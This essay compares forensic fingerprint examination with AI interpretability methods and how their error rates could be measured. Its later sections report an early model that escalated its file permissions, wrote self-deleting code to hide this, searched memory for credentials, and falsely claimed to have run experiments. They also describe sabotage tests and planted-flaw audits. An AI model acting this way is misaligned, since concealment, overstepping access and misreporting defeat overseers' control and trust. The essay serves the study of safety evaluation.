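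*Weights Read and Write Features* (2026), a later analysis, splits the weights of GPT-2's heads into smaller parts. It confirms that one of the S-inhibition heads influences a name mover in the way Wang and colleagues described. But in the example with Mary and John, an important part of the name mover's effect was to make female names more likely and male names less likely. The head copied nearly all the names in the earlier test, so this does not make the label "name mover" wrong, but the label leaves out part of what the head does.

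The most convincing tests use the whole explanation to predict something new. Wang and colleagues reasoned that if GPT-2 finds the answer by detecting which name is repeated, repeating both names should cause more errors. They inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before John gives away the milk. The model then ranked the wrong name above the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence repeated John's name instead, the rate was 0.4%, so the added length did not cause the errors.

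That result supports the general account of repeated names more than the role of any particular head. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have thought of these sentences without knowing the circuit. They also found that the S-inhibition heads now attended to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John", which their original explanation did not cover.

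## Where does the comparison fail because model internals can be measured?

"Interpretability in the Wild" explains how GPT-2 handles "Mary" and "John", and tests that explanation by running the model on new sentences and counting its mistakes. A fingerprint examiner can't run a test like this, because the examiner has one distorted impression and cannot make the finger touch the glass again. This difference is the strongest reason to reject the comparison, because the 2009 committee criticised people who had to judge by eye, and someone who can measure everything inside a model does not have to.

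### What researchers can do that examiners cannot

A latent print keeps only part of a finger's detail, but a computer can record every activation in a model exactly. *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* notes that researchers can record how every unit of an artificial network responds to as many inputs as they like, often millions. The committee had objected that fingerprint examiners left no record from which anyone could reconstruct a comparison. Anyone with the same model weights and text can reproduce the activations. But the activations don't include the reasoning that led a researcher to a label, so the researcher still has to write that down.

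Researchers can also repeat a run, because a model with fixed weights computes the same activations for the same text every time, apart from tiny rounding differences. A fingerprint examiner could attribute almost any difference between two prints to distortion, but a researcher can't explain away a result that way if the invented "transport delays" feature is inactive on the headline about trains out of Milan. The researcher can then change one word and run the model again, so that any change in the activation must come from that word. Klotz and colleagues used the same principle when they made pairs of pictures that differed in one respect.

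Fingerprint examiners, unlike DNA analysts, had no figures for how common each detail was. Anyone who can run a model can measure how common a feature is by counting the tokens it is active on. If it is active on 120 of a million randomly chosen tokens, its frequency is 0.012%, with a margin of error of about 0.002 percentage points. That figure holds only for the kind of text the tokens came from. Examiners also never found out from casework whether they were right, but a researcher who predicts from a label that a feature will be active on a sentence can run the model and check within seconds.

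Researchers can alter a model's components to test the kind of explanation that a fingerprint examiner can only assert. Terry Green decided that part of the Madrid print came from a separate touch, but he could not run an experiment to check. A researcher who thinks a component plays no part in a task can switch it off and see whether the output changes.

Nobody in 2009 could calculate how closely prints from different fingers might agree by chance. Researchers studying an AI model can compare a result with those from null models. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* adds that, besides randomising a whole network, they can scramble one block of it or randomly rotate the activations at one layer. Some of these comparisons take no more computing than a single run of the model.

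Researchers can answer most of the committee's objections with these advantages, but only if they use them. Someone who reads a feature's top 20 examples and then names it has used almost none of these advantages. Measurement also doesn't settle where to set a threshold. The experts in Kim and colleagues' study saw the same recorded activations and still disagreed about how strict to be.

### Networks built around a known answer

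The FBI could score its examiners because it knew who had left each print. To score an interpretability method the same way, researchers need a network whose inner workings they already know. Nobody knows the inner workings of an ordinary trained model, so researchers build networks that work in a way they have chosen in advance.

One way is to write a short program in RASP, a programming language whose operations correspond to those of a transformer, the design behind most language models. A compiler called Tracr turns the program into weights. These don't resemble the weights of trained networks, so researchers then train a second network to carry out the same steps in the same components with more natural weights. InterpBench is a collection of such networks.

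In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) added eight cases to this collection. They trained a program on 25 cases to recognise which connections belong to a circuit, and tested it on 16 others. Their measure is roughly the chance that the program scores a connection from the true circuit higher than one from outside it. Guessing would give 0.5, and the program's median was 0.946.

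That is a good result, but most connections lie outside the circuit. If 10 connections out of 1,000 belonged to it, then at 0.946 an average true connection would still rank below about 53 false ones (990 × 0.054). The measure also covers only which connections matter, not whether anyone can correctly name what they do, although the original program would supply the answer.

Tan and colleagues limit their conclusions to networks of this kind and know of no established way to obtain a provably correct circuit for a real transformer.

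Researchers can create artificial data in which they know the true features. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) created 16,384 features, each with its own direction in a 768-dimensional space. They built each set of activations by adding up the directions of the active features, about 34 at a time. To imitate language, they made some features occur together and allowed some to be active only when a more general one was, as "golden retriever" implies "dog".

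They then trained several types of SAE and matched each SAE feature to the planted feature it most resembled. Precision is the share of the SAE feature's activations on which the planted feature was really present. Recall is the share of the planted feature's appearances that the SAE feature caught. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The best type of SAE had an average F1 score of about 0.88. If precision and recall were equal, a feature would be wrong 12% of the times it fired and would miss 12% of the planted feature's appearances. Simple classifiers trained with the planted answers averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features, so the activations held most of the information that the SAEs missed.

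The results depend on how researchers make the data. Matryoshka SAEs did best in this test. They learn general features before specific ones, which suits data with planted general and specific features. Korznikov and colleagues planted features without this structure, and Matryoshka SAEs were among the three types that recovered few of them. The two tests also used different measures of success. When Korznikov and colleagues made all their features equally common, one type of SAE recovered 99.9% of them. Another recovered only 3 of the 3,200, although it still reconstructed about two thirds of the variance.

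Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that their findings carry over to language models because the artificial data reproduce several known patterns. For example, SAEs do worse than trained classifiers in both settings, and the SAEs that reconstruct activations best are not the ones with the best features. They also caution that real features may not all be single directions, that nobody knows how many there are or how often they occur together, and that real networks may have properties nobody has thought to imitate.

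They therefore treat the benchmark as a minimum test. An SAE that fails when every feature is a direction, as the method assumes, is unlikely to work on a real model, and one that passes may still fail there. This is mostly right, though a failure could also mean that the artificial data are harder than real activations in some way. Planted features can also help test the usual measures of SAE quality. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) describes checking whether an SAE's scores rise with its true quality, which nobody can do on a real language model.

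Fingerprint researchers have more realistic test cases with known answers than interpretability researchers, whose cases come from artificial networks and data. The fingerprint tests used prints left by real fingers on real surfaces, the same kind of prints found in casework.

### Measured activations and inferred meanings

Even a perfect record of a model's activations does not show what they represent. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that translates "the doctor" into Spanish as "el doctor", the masculine form. Suppose one unit causes this choice, and in the available text every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. The unit's activations fit "doctor" and "male" equally well, and more text of the same kind would not show which one it detects. If it detects doctors, the model assumes that doctors are men,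 but if it detects men, the unit is no evidence of bias.

A researcher can easily separate the two labels by writing a sentence about a man who is not a doctor, but has to think of the second label first.

### When either of two components is enough

Interventions can also leave more than one explanation consistent with the results. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* analyzes a tiny network whose input X is 0 or 1. Two components, A and B, each copy the input. The output Y is 1 if at least one of them is 1, so Y always equals X.

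| Intervention | Output when X = 0 | Output when X = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 |
| Remove A (set it to 0) | 0 | 1 |
| Remove B (set it to 0) | 0 | 1 |
| Remove both | 0 | 0 |
| Force A to 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Force B to 1 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose components A and B can each reproduce a behaviour alone. A researcher who removed one component at a time would see no change and might conclude that neither matters. In a test of which components are sufficient, A, B and the two together would all get a perfect score. Preferring the smallest circuit would still leave A and B tied, as would any rule that treats them alike, because they are interchangeable.

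The last two rows of the table do show which circuit is correct. When X is 0 and the researcher forces A to 1, the output changes to 1. If the circuit were B alone, forcing A would leave the output at 0. Forcing B to 1 rules out A alone in the same way. Only the circuit with both components matches every row.

In this tiny network, anyone can see which intervention to try. In a large one, a second pathway may work only in some contexts, and researchers do not know beforehand which intervention would reveal it. This kind of redundancy exists in real models. When researchers switched off GPT-2's name mover heads, backup heads took over. Researchers also need separate evidence to call a pathway a "backup". In the tiny network, a researcher who found A first might call B its backup, although nothing distinguishes them.

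### How many explanations can fit

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether the evidence can single out one explanation (identifiability). They used networks so small that a computer could list every possible circuit.

In their main example, they trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network can build XOR from simpler logical steps in several ways. It could check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. It could also check whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, then combine the answers.

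Méloux and colleagues tried every circuit in the network and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own. For each circuit, they looked for ways to read every unit as a logical step consistent with its activations. They found an average of 535.8 readings per circuit, about 45,500 in total.

They then worked in the opposite direction, writing down two algorithms for XOR and searching the network for units that behaved like either one's intermediate steps. To count as a match, patching the units had to change the output exactly as the algorithm predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm, so interventions alone had not shown which algorithm the network used.

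The problem was worse in larger networks. When the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations per network rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first approach and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. No network had exactly one explanation with the first approach.

These totals overstate how many different algorithms fit, because Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two different places as two explanations. They also found fewer explanations when a network learned several tasks at once, though the decline levelled off after four tasks. This gives some hope for language models, which learn many tasks. But part of a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones still had 3,209 valid circuits. Méloux and colleagues accept that language models may be different, but argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears at that scale has to show why.

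### When a patch opens an unused path

Researchers can also cause a change that looks like evidence for an explanation while the model normally does something else. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, described how this happens in subspace patching, where a researcher replaces only the part of the activations that lies along a chosen direction. If h is the list of activations in the current run, h′ is the list from another run, and v is a direction of length 1, then

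patched activations = h + (v · h′ − v · h) v

Their toy network takes a number x, computes three hidden values (x, 0, x), and outputs

y = 0 × first + 2 × second + 1 × third = x

The first hidden value carries the input but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero. Only the third passes the input on to the output.

Suppose a researcher patches values from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1, along the direction v = (1/√2, 1/√2, 0), which mixes the first two hidden values equally. The hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 0 × 3 + 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5. The researcher would expect this result after finding where the network stores its input. But the patch produced it by using the difference in the first value to switch on the second, and the network normally sends nothing along that path.

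Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 on the task with Mary and John. They looked for directions that seemed to carry the order of the names, and patched in their values from a sentence with the names reversed. They searched one MLP layer, which earlier work had found unimportant for the task, and the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. They then repeated the MLP patch after removing the part of the direction that the layer's output weights map to zero, and ran a corresponding check on the residual stream direction.

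| What they patched | Share of the preference for the right name removed | Answers changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| One direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without the ignored part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| One direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction in the corresponding check | 127.5% | 63.1% |

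A share above 100% means the model came to prefer the wrong name on average. In the MLP layer, changing one direction had a large effect, while changing the whole layer, including that direction, slightly helped the right answer. Removing the ignored part also eliminated most of the effect. The residual stream direction kept most of its effect in the corresponding check. Makelov and colleagues do not reject subspace patching, but they want further evidence that the model normally uses the patched direction.

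Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who had developed the search method, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* and call the effect a fact about the geometry of the network's activations. They apply the check to the toy network's third hidden value, which Makelov and colleagues consider genuine. Without the ignored part, the patch gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the check would reject the right answer.

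That figure depends on leaving the shortened direction at its reduced length, as Wu and colleagues do, although they note that Makelov and colleagues stretch it back to length 1 in their code. With that step, the patch gives 5 again and the third value passes, but the misleading direction also gives 5. Either way, the check cannot distinguish the two directions in the toy network. This supports the reply, but it is little evidence about GPT-2.

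Wu and colleagues also consider the GPT-2 evidence weak. In their view, a patch that changes only 4.2% of answers is a failed result, and they had reached about 85% in a study of another model. They add that the measure in the middle column can mislead, because it would count a drop in the right name's probability from 50.5% to 50.25% as removing about half the preference. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated part of this criticism. They argued that several components often contribute to one function, so a component matters if patching it removes half the preference, even if that alone rarely changes the answer.

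The two groups largely agree on the numbers. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, they found about 4% in the MLP layer and 70% in the residual stream. The groups disagree about what the numbers mean, and for the toy network that question may have no right answer. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that describing the network's hidden values along rotated axes makes the "illusory" direction the one that carries the signal. In GPT-2, a similar change of axes would have to mix separate parts of the model, which is one reason they think the distinction is real there.

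### Does a label have a true answer?

A fingerprint comes from one particular finger, even if nobody ever learns whose it was, and an examiner who names another finger is wrong. Black-box studies depend on this fact. It gives fingerprint comparison a large advantage over feature labeling, where there may be no single correct label.

One reason is that descriptions can differ in detail. "People fed up with waiting" and "complaints about lateness" might predict the invented feature's activations equally well. Another is that a feature can be a blend. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso planted 16,384 known features, but their SAEs had only 4,096 features to represent them, which encourages an SAE to mix several planted features into one. The correct description of a mixed feature lists everything in the mix, so any short label leaves something out.

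A realist would reply that the model still carries out one definite computation, even if it is hard to describe. On this view, interpretability is like identifying the finger that left a print, and researchers need better evidence. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* accepts that someone can hold this view, but points out that a realist who claims to have found the true algorithm needs evidence that rules out its rivals. A preference for simple explanations may not be enough, since the two smallest circuits in the network with A and B are exactly the same size.

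A pragmatist would reply that an explanation only has to be useful, for example for predicting what a model will do or showing how to change it. Classical mechanics has two formulations that describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions, and Méloux and colleagues cite them as a case where incompatible theories coexist. If two labels predict a feature's activations equally well on every text, a pragmatist can use either.

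Nobody tests every text. "Doctor" and "male" were equally useful on the text in Lee and colleagues' example, but they would give different answers on a text about a woman doctor. A pragmatist therefore has to say what the explanation is for and on which inputs it has to work. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* asks researchers to state three things: which questions the explanation should answer, what kinds of explanation they will consider, and how they will measure its errors. Which explanation does best is then a matter of fact. If several do equally well, researchers should report all of them.

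Because researchers can measure a feature's activations, they can measure a label's errors without deciding whether it is the true label. For example, they can check the claim that the label "delays" predicts a feature's activations on news articles with a 5% error rate. The claim that the feature represents delays is stronger, and a realist who makes it would need to rule out the other labels that fit.

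A fingerprint examiner who cannot tell which of two fingers left a print answers "inconclusive", meaning that the print has one true source but is too poor to reveal it. When a researcher cannot choose between two labels, there may likewise be too little evidence to identify the right one, or both labels may be equally good descriptions.

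## How could the error rate of interpretability claims be measured?

Most feature labels don't need a measured error rate. A researcher who labels a thousand features to find ten worth studying can tolerate many wrong labels, because later experiments will expose them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* demands statistical evidence but exempts exploratory work, which generates hypotheses instead of testing them. A wrong label does more harm once somebody cites it as evidence about whether a model is safe.

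### Feature labels in safety assessments

Anthropic's 2026 system card (the report that accompanies a new model) for Claude Mythos Preview describes an early version of the model that needed to edit files it didn't have permission to edit. The model put code that would run with greater permissions into a configuration file, and wrote the code to delete itself afterwards. The model wrote in a code comment that the deletion kept later file comparisons clean, an explanation Anthropic calls technically plausible. Features labelled "strategic manipulation" were active as the model ran the cleanup, and a feature for concealed or deceptive actions was active as it wrote the line that triggered the exploit.

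Anthropic concluded from this and similar episodes that the early versions were aware that their actions were deceptive, even where their output and written reasoning left this ambiguous. Transformer's news article *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reported that the model's inner workings suggested it knew it was breaking rules and then lied about it.

The labels matter here because the visible text fits both an innocent and a guilty reading. If the "strategic manipulation" feature responds to any code that deals with permissions and deleted files, it would also be active during an honest cleanup. A reader would need to know how often the feature is active in such cases.

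Anthropic did have other evidence. The model had described its own approach as "sneaky", and an activation verbalizer, a tool that turns activations into sentences, described the step as a "cleanup to avoid detection". Anthropic warns that the verbalizer can produce false details, but regards a concept that appears in its output at several tokens as solid evidence. Such consistency shows that the tool's results are repeatable, but the tool could make the same mistake at every token.

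Anthropic also tested one label by intervention. An early version of the model had searched a computer's memory for login credentials it had not been given. When researchers subtracted the direction of the "unsafe and risky code" feature from the model's activations, the model did its task by ordinary means. Adding the direction also reduced searching, because the model refused more often. Anthropic suggests that the feature represents both the risky action and a negative connotation, which leads to a refusal at high strength. That may be right, and the feature clearly affects the model. But the researchers could have reconciled the label with an increase in searching just as easily, so the test would have been stronger if they had predicted beforehand whether searching would increase or decrease.

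To monitor training more widely, Anthropic flagged transcripts in which a chosen feature's highest activation was in the top 1% for a comparison set. Each feature therefore flags about one ordinary transcript in 100. With 50 independent features, about 40% of ordinary transcripts would be flagged at least once (1 − 0.99^50). Anthropic removed groups of transcripts in which the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction, and people reviewed the most worrying of the rest. This filtering is sensible, and the need for it shows that a feature can fit its label without being evidence of the model's intentions.

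Later assessments rely on models for more of the interpretation. For Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) on Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, a Claude-based investigator looked for differences between what the model had written and a tool's descriptions, in words, of the model's activations. Claude then grouped the findings, and people reviewed the groups. In one example, the model said that a new game strategy had won "in my runs", although it had no way to run code. The tool described the model as "inventing a narrative of having run the experiment". A reader can confirm from the transcript that the claim was false, but not that the model represented it as false. Anthropic concluded that none of the patterns indicated significant misalignment, so reassuring conclusions can also depend on such interpretations.

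Exploratory work can easily end up being used as safety evidence. One of Anthropic's risk reports lists exploratory interpretability work in support of the claim that a model could not undermine its own alignment assessment. A label written for exploration needs testing before it can support such a claim.

### Safeguards from forensic laboratories

Forensic laboratories have ways to reduce and count such errors. The simplest is to have examiners record their observations before they see the suspected answer. In the Mayfield case, Terry Green changed five of his seven original marks after seeing Mayfield's print. A laboratory can require examiners to save their marks on the latent print before they open the exemplar, and to record any later changes separately. Examiners can still revise their marks, but a reviewer can see which details they marked only after the comparison began.

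An interpretability researcher can do the same by writing a description of a feature and predicting its activity on new sentences before reading the suggested label. Before examining a suspicious transcript, the researcher can also write down which features should be active if the model is hiding something and which if it is not.

In blind verification, the person who checks a conclusion doesn't know what the first examiner concluded. NIST cites a standard for blind verification that a professional working group on fingerprints issued in 2011. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how the Houston Forensic Science Center does this for bullets and cartridge cases. A second examiner studies the same evidence without seeing the first examiner's notes or conclusions. The manager reviews both results before the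 two examiners discuss them.

To check a feature label, the second judge would look at activating examples without seeing the label. These should differ from the examples the first judge saw, since two people who read the same 20 texts can easily make the same mistake. The manager should then compare the two judges' predictions on new text rather than their labels, because people can describe the same pattern in different words. The reviewers of Claude's grouped findings, by contrast, started from conclusions that Claude had already reached.

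Neither safeguard measures how often judges are wrong. The Houston laboratory measures this by hiding test items in ordinary work, a practice it began in 2015 and extended to fingerprint comparison in 2017. Volunteers press their fingers onto a clean surface, varying the pressure and twisting. Quality staff, who work separately from the examiners, dust the prints, lift them with tape and put them on the police department's usual cards, with an invented address and a sketch of where the print was found. They have also entered exemplars in the local database under false names. The cards reach the examiners through the police property room, as real evidence does. By the end of 2018, the laboratory had submitted 973 hidden items across all its disciplines, and its analysts had recognised only 51 of them as tests.

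Hiding the fact that a task is a test can affect the measured error rate. Hundl and colleagues cite a 1977 national study in which laboratories made more errors of both kinds on hidden tests than on declared ones.

Houston also ran the blind test that revealed failures of the computer search. CSAFE reports that the examiners made no false positives on 376 latent prints in 144 hidden cases. When the computer listed the true source, they missed it only twice, but they found no match for 41% of the prints even though the source was in the database. If the prints count as independent trials, the false positive rate could still be as high as 0.8% by the rule of three.

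A record without errors may include few definite answers. Neuman, Hundl and colleagues (2022) report in *Blind testing in firearms* that Houston aims to make hidden test cases about 5% of its firearms output. Staff keep track of the right answers by marking bullets with ink that shows only under ultraviolet light. Examiners made no false identifications or eliminations in 51 cases. But they answered "inconclusive" on 106 of the 143 comparisons between items from different guns. With no errors in the remaining 37, the true error rate could still be nearly 8%.

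An AI company could test its researchers by having the software they use to read features secretly show the wrong feature's label for about one feature in 20. If a researcher cites one of these labels as evidence in a draft assessment, the company has found a false positive. Someone would have to correct the labels before the company published the assessment. Houston takes a similar precaution by using its fake prints only for property and nonviolent crimes, so that they do not enter state or federal databases.

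### A study with known answers

Results from hidden tests accumulate slowly, so a laboratory would also want a larger study like the FBI's. If the study tested judgements of the claim "this trained model has a feature that represents what the label describes", its organisers would need examples for which they know whether the claim is true.

Published explanations are a poor source of right answers. Haklay and colleagues found that explanations of circuits can be subjective or incomplete, and that a model can sometimes reproduce them from superficial cues without doing the experiments.

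The organisers can instead set a standard in advance. For example, they might count a label as true if it predicts the feature's activity on new text, including near misses, with error rates below 5%, and if changing the feature alters the model's output as the label predicts. Anyone can repeat these measurements, though meeting the standard does not prove that the label is the only correct description.

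The study would then go as follows:

1. The organisers draw features at random and test their labels until they have 100 that meet the standard.
2. They prepare 70 false items by swapping labels between features, half of them between unrelated features and half between similar ones. They test each swapped label on new activations too, and discard any that happens to fit.
3. They add 30 features from null models, such as networks with random weights, each with the best label anyone can write for it.
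4. They shuffle the 200 items, remove anything that reveals where an item came from, and give judges the evidence that researchers normally use.
5. Each judge writes a description before seeing the label, and then answers "accept", "reject" or "inconclusive".
6. Several judges work separately on the same items, and some items return weeks later under new numbers, so that the organisers can measure reproducibility and repeatability.

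A study needs to report results for the null-model items separately, because a label can accurately describe a feature even in a random network. If judges accept many of these items, the evidence they normally see is not enough to support claims about what a model has learned, however carefully they read it.

These invented results show how the calculation works:

| Item | Shown | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
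| Label that meets the standard | 100 | 90 |
| Label from an unrelated feature | 35 | 1 |
| Label from a similar feature | 35 | 7 |
| Null-model feature with its best label | 30 | 4 |

Judges accepted 12 of the 100 false items and 90 of the 100 true ones. As with declared fingerprint matches, the share of accepted labels that are false also depends on how many labels are false to begin with. If 30% are false, judges would wrongly accept 0.3 × 0.12 = 0.036 of all labels and correctly accept 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63, so about 5% of accepted labels (0.036 / 0.666) would be false.

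| Labels that are false before judging | Accepted labels that are false |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5% |
| 30% | 5.4% |
| 60% | 16.7% |

To estimate the share of false labels, the organisers have to draw a separate random sample of ordinary labels and test each against the standard. If 60 out of 200 fail, the share is about 30%. They can't take the share from the study itself, because they chose to make half of its items false.

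The 5% figure is uncertain even if the 30% is right. Finding 12 errors in 100 is consistent with a true error rate between about 6% and 20%, which would make between 3% and 9% of accepted labels false. The share would also be nearly 9% if most wrong labels in practice resemble labels from similar features, which judges accepted 20% of the time. To show an error rate below 1%, judges would have to assess about 300 false items without a mistake, as fingerprint examiners would. The study should also report its rates with and without the inconclusive answers.

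### From labels to claims about deception

A feature can represent concealment when the model is only reading about it, so even a perfect label would not show whether Mythos Preview was hiding something. To test a claim that it was, researchers need transcripts in which they know whether the model was trying to hide something.

Such transcripts already exist. In a test called SHADE-Arena, Anthropic tells a model to complete an ordinary task and a harmful side task without arousing suspicion. Anthropic also has transcripts of the ordinary tasks alone, and reports that its AI monitor wrongly flags about 2% of them. Researchers could measure the false positive rate of the "concealment" feature in the same way. They would also need transcripts in which the model deletes files or works around an obstacle for an honest reason, because these look most like the suspicious cases.

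A model that hides something because researchers told it to may differ internally from one that does so unprompted, much as prints that volunteers leave in a laboratory differ from prints found at crime scenes. Results from models told to hide something would need the same caution as results from laboratory prints.

### What researchers already do

Blind auditing exercises come closest to this kind of test. One group trains a model to have a hidden flaw, and another group searches for the flaw without knowing what it is. The first group knows the right answer because it planted the flaw.

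Anthropic ran a related test in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (2026), using models that researchers had trained to sabotage the company. Such sabotage is a practical danger because Anthropic uses Claude models to write research code and assess the alignment of other models. As the title indicates, the company's auditing methods could catch a model that sabotaged overtly, but a model that hid its sabotage would be a harder test.

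Planted flaws test a whole investigation, including the choice of what to examine, but each provides little data. If four teams investigated four different flawed models and all succeeded, the true failure rate could still be as high as 53%. Because teams that know a model is flawed can't be wrong in saying so, the organisers should also include some models with no planted flaw, as the equivalent of nonmated pairs. Teams may also find a flaw by talking to the model or reading its training data, so a success does not show that any particular feature label was right.

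*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes standards for reporting results. Besides defining the question and comparing the result with null models, researchers would report how much error remains in their best explanation and how far the result changes with different data, random starting points and choices of analysis. They would also state whether the claim is descriptive, predictive, causal or mechanistic, and which rival explanations remain. For the "strategic manipulation" feature, researchers following these rules would have to say whether they are claiming that the feature was active, that it affected the model's behaviour, or that the model was aware of deceiving someone, since each claim needs different evidence.

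Researchers are meant to follow these reporting rules literally, but the paper does not require them to use its mathematical notation. As the paper acknowledges, they can still choose a question that favours their preferred explanation. They would have to disclose the choice, which helps readers but does not supply an error rate.

Lee and colleagues judge interpretability methods by three scientific standards. A claim is falsifiable if a test could prove it wrong. It is reproducible if researchers find the same mechanism in repeated runs and after small changes. It is predictive if researchers can use it to predict correctly what will happen under new conditions. They compare SAEs, two older methods (probes and attention patterns) and concept bottleneck models, which are networks that experts train to identify a set of named concepts and then base their answer on them.

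| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention patterns | No | No | No |
| Probes | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

No method meets all three standards. The ratings are based on the researchers' judgement of the literature, not on an experiment, so another group might fill in the table differently. They are a reasonable guide to what is missing, but a rating of "maybe" is not an error rate. A label with that rating could be wrong one time in ten or one time in a thousand.

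### Cost, transfer and usefulness

Testing takes time that researchers could spend on new discoveries. If a judge needs five minutes per item, 200 items take about 17 hours, and five judges need about 83 hours in total, plus the time to prepare the items. Anthropic's assessment of Mythos Preview used many hundreds of hours of expert time, so a study on this scale is feasible for claims that matter to a release. Some of the analysis also needs little computing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that researchers can estimate uncertainty by resampling activations they have already stored. The time would be hard to justify for every label in an exploratory paper, but those labels don't need testing.

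More seriously, an error rate measured on one model may not hold for the next. Lee and colleagues describe a feature for refusing requests that researchers found in chat-formatted text but that did not carry over to ordinary web text. Anthropic found that the effects of individual features often changed during the later stages of training, and it did much of its analysis on early versions of Mythos Preview. A rate measured on one version could therefore be out of date by release.

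Forensic scientists address a similar problem by testing continually. *Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing*, a law review article, describes the Houston laboratory's aim of finding an error rate for each discipline as practised there. An AI company could likewise repeat a small study on each model it assesses. If the rate stayed near 5% over several models, that would be some reason to expect a similar rate on the next. If it varied between 2% and 40%, readers would know not to rely on labels from an untested model.

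Some researchers worry that strict standards would stifle a young science. Chris Olah and Adam Jermyn's defence of judging by eye is persuasive on this point, because researchers can't design a good test before they have some idea of what is inside a model. Requiring tests for every observation would probably do more harm than good. But the Mythos Preview labels appeared in an assessment that other people used to judge the risks of a finished product. Requiring tests at that stage leaves researchers free to explore beforehand.

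Others hold that usefulness is enough to validate an explanation. Lee and colleagues cite a concept bottleneck model for knee X-rays that became more accurate when experts corrected its concepts. Anyone who only wants better diagnoses can measure that improvement directly and has little need for the concepts' error rate. But *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* warns that a test of usefulness needs a null model and a measure of uncertainty, because a random network might do equally well.

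Usefulness is harder to measure when the goal is to detect whether a model was hiding something. A doctor may eventually learn whether a diagnosis was right, but a safety team that clears a model because its "concealment" features were inactive may not learn of its mistake until the model has caused harm.
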